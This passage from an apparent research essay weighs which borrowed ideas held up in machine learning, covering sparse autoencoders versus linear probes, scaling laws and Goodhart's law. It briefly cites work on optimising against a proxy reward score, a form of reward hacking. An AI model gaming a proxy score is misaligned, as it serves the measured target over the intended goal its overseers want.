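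Most of these studies looked at one example in detail, and their comparisons with simpler methods were not always rigorous. For instance, deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the bias task too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes researchers for mostly judging sparse autoencoders by indirect measures, such as how accurately they rebuild a layer's activity. In its tests under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, classifiers trained on the autoencoders' features had no consistent advantage over standard methods.

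In Google DeepMind's test for harmful intent, the baseline, a linear probe, beat sparse autoencoders. The probe is a weighted sum of the layer's raw activity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the test on prompts unlike those used for training, and add that such probes also take little compute.

A sparse autoencoder's features may be real even if it fails to beat a probe, since a probe starts from labelled examples of what it should find, and the autoencoder may find things that nobody thought to label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows a more basic problem by testing four leading designs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the designs account for about 71% of the variation in the data but recover only 7% to 9% of the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. This is an example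 of Goodhart's law, because researchers had made reconstruction a target.

### What the successes have in common

These ideas may have held up because they concern large aggregates or the effects of optimisation, and make no claim about what any particular part of a network does. Loss is an average over billions of tokens, μP concerns sums over thousands of weights, and Goodhart's law describes what happens when something maximises a score. Sparse coding fits this explanation closely. Its account of which patterns an efficient code for images would contain was very successful, but the hope that each learned feature would be a real component of a language model has so far fared much worse.

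But many failed expectations were also about aggregates or optimisation. The statistician's warning about overfitting concerns both, and Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the training score as the proxy. Yet a large network can reach zero training error and still improve on new data. The limit on step size also concerns optimisation, but networks routinely train at that limit without diverging. Some intuitions that held up involve neither aggregates nor optimisation. An induction head is a specific component with a specific job, and least privilege can be applied without a theory of how a program works.

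The mathematics of very wide networks was only a partial success, because knowing that these networks approach some limit was not enough to decide which limit describes the networks people train. Yang and colleagues mention another way of scaling the step size that also leads to a well-defined limit, but in that limit the network stops learning new features, and the best settings do not carry over from small models. The simpler limits are still valuable for theory. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) uses tools from statistical physics to show that infinitely wide convolutional networks can learn efficiently when the right answer depends on small regions of the input.

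Measurement separates the cases better, although the argument is partly circular, because nobody would call an import successful if measurements had gone against it. A reader can still check whether someone made a risky prediction before others came to depend on the idea. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size would beat it, and Gao and colleagues extended their curve to 60 times as many responses as they had seen. With sparse autoencoders, the demanding comparisons came after many researchers had committed to the method.

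Kaplan and colleagues' advice is an awkward case because it was wrong even though they had measured a great deal before anyone followed it. Their measurements came from small models trained on one learning-rate schedule, and developers applied the result to models thousands of times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues discovered the mistake when they varied the schedule and then ran a full-sized test.
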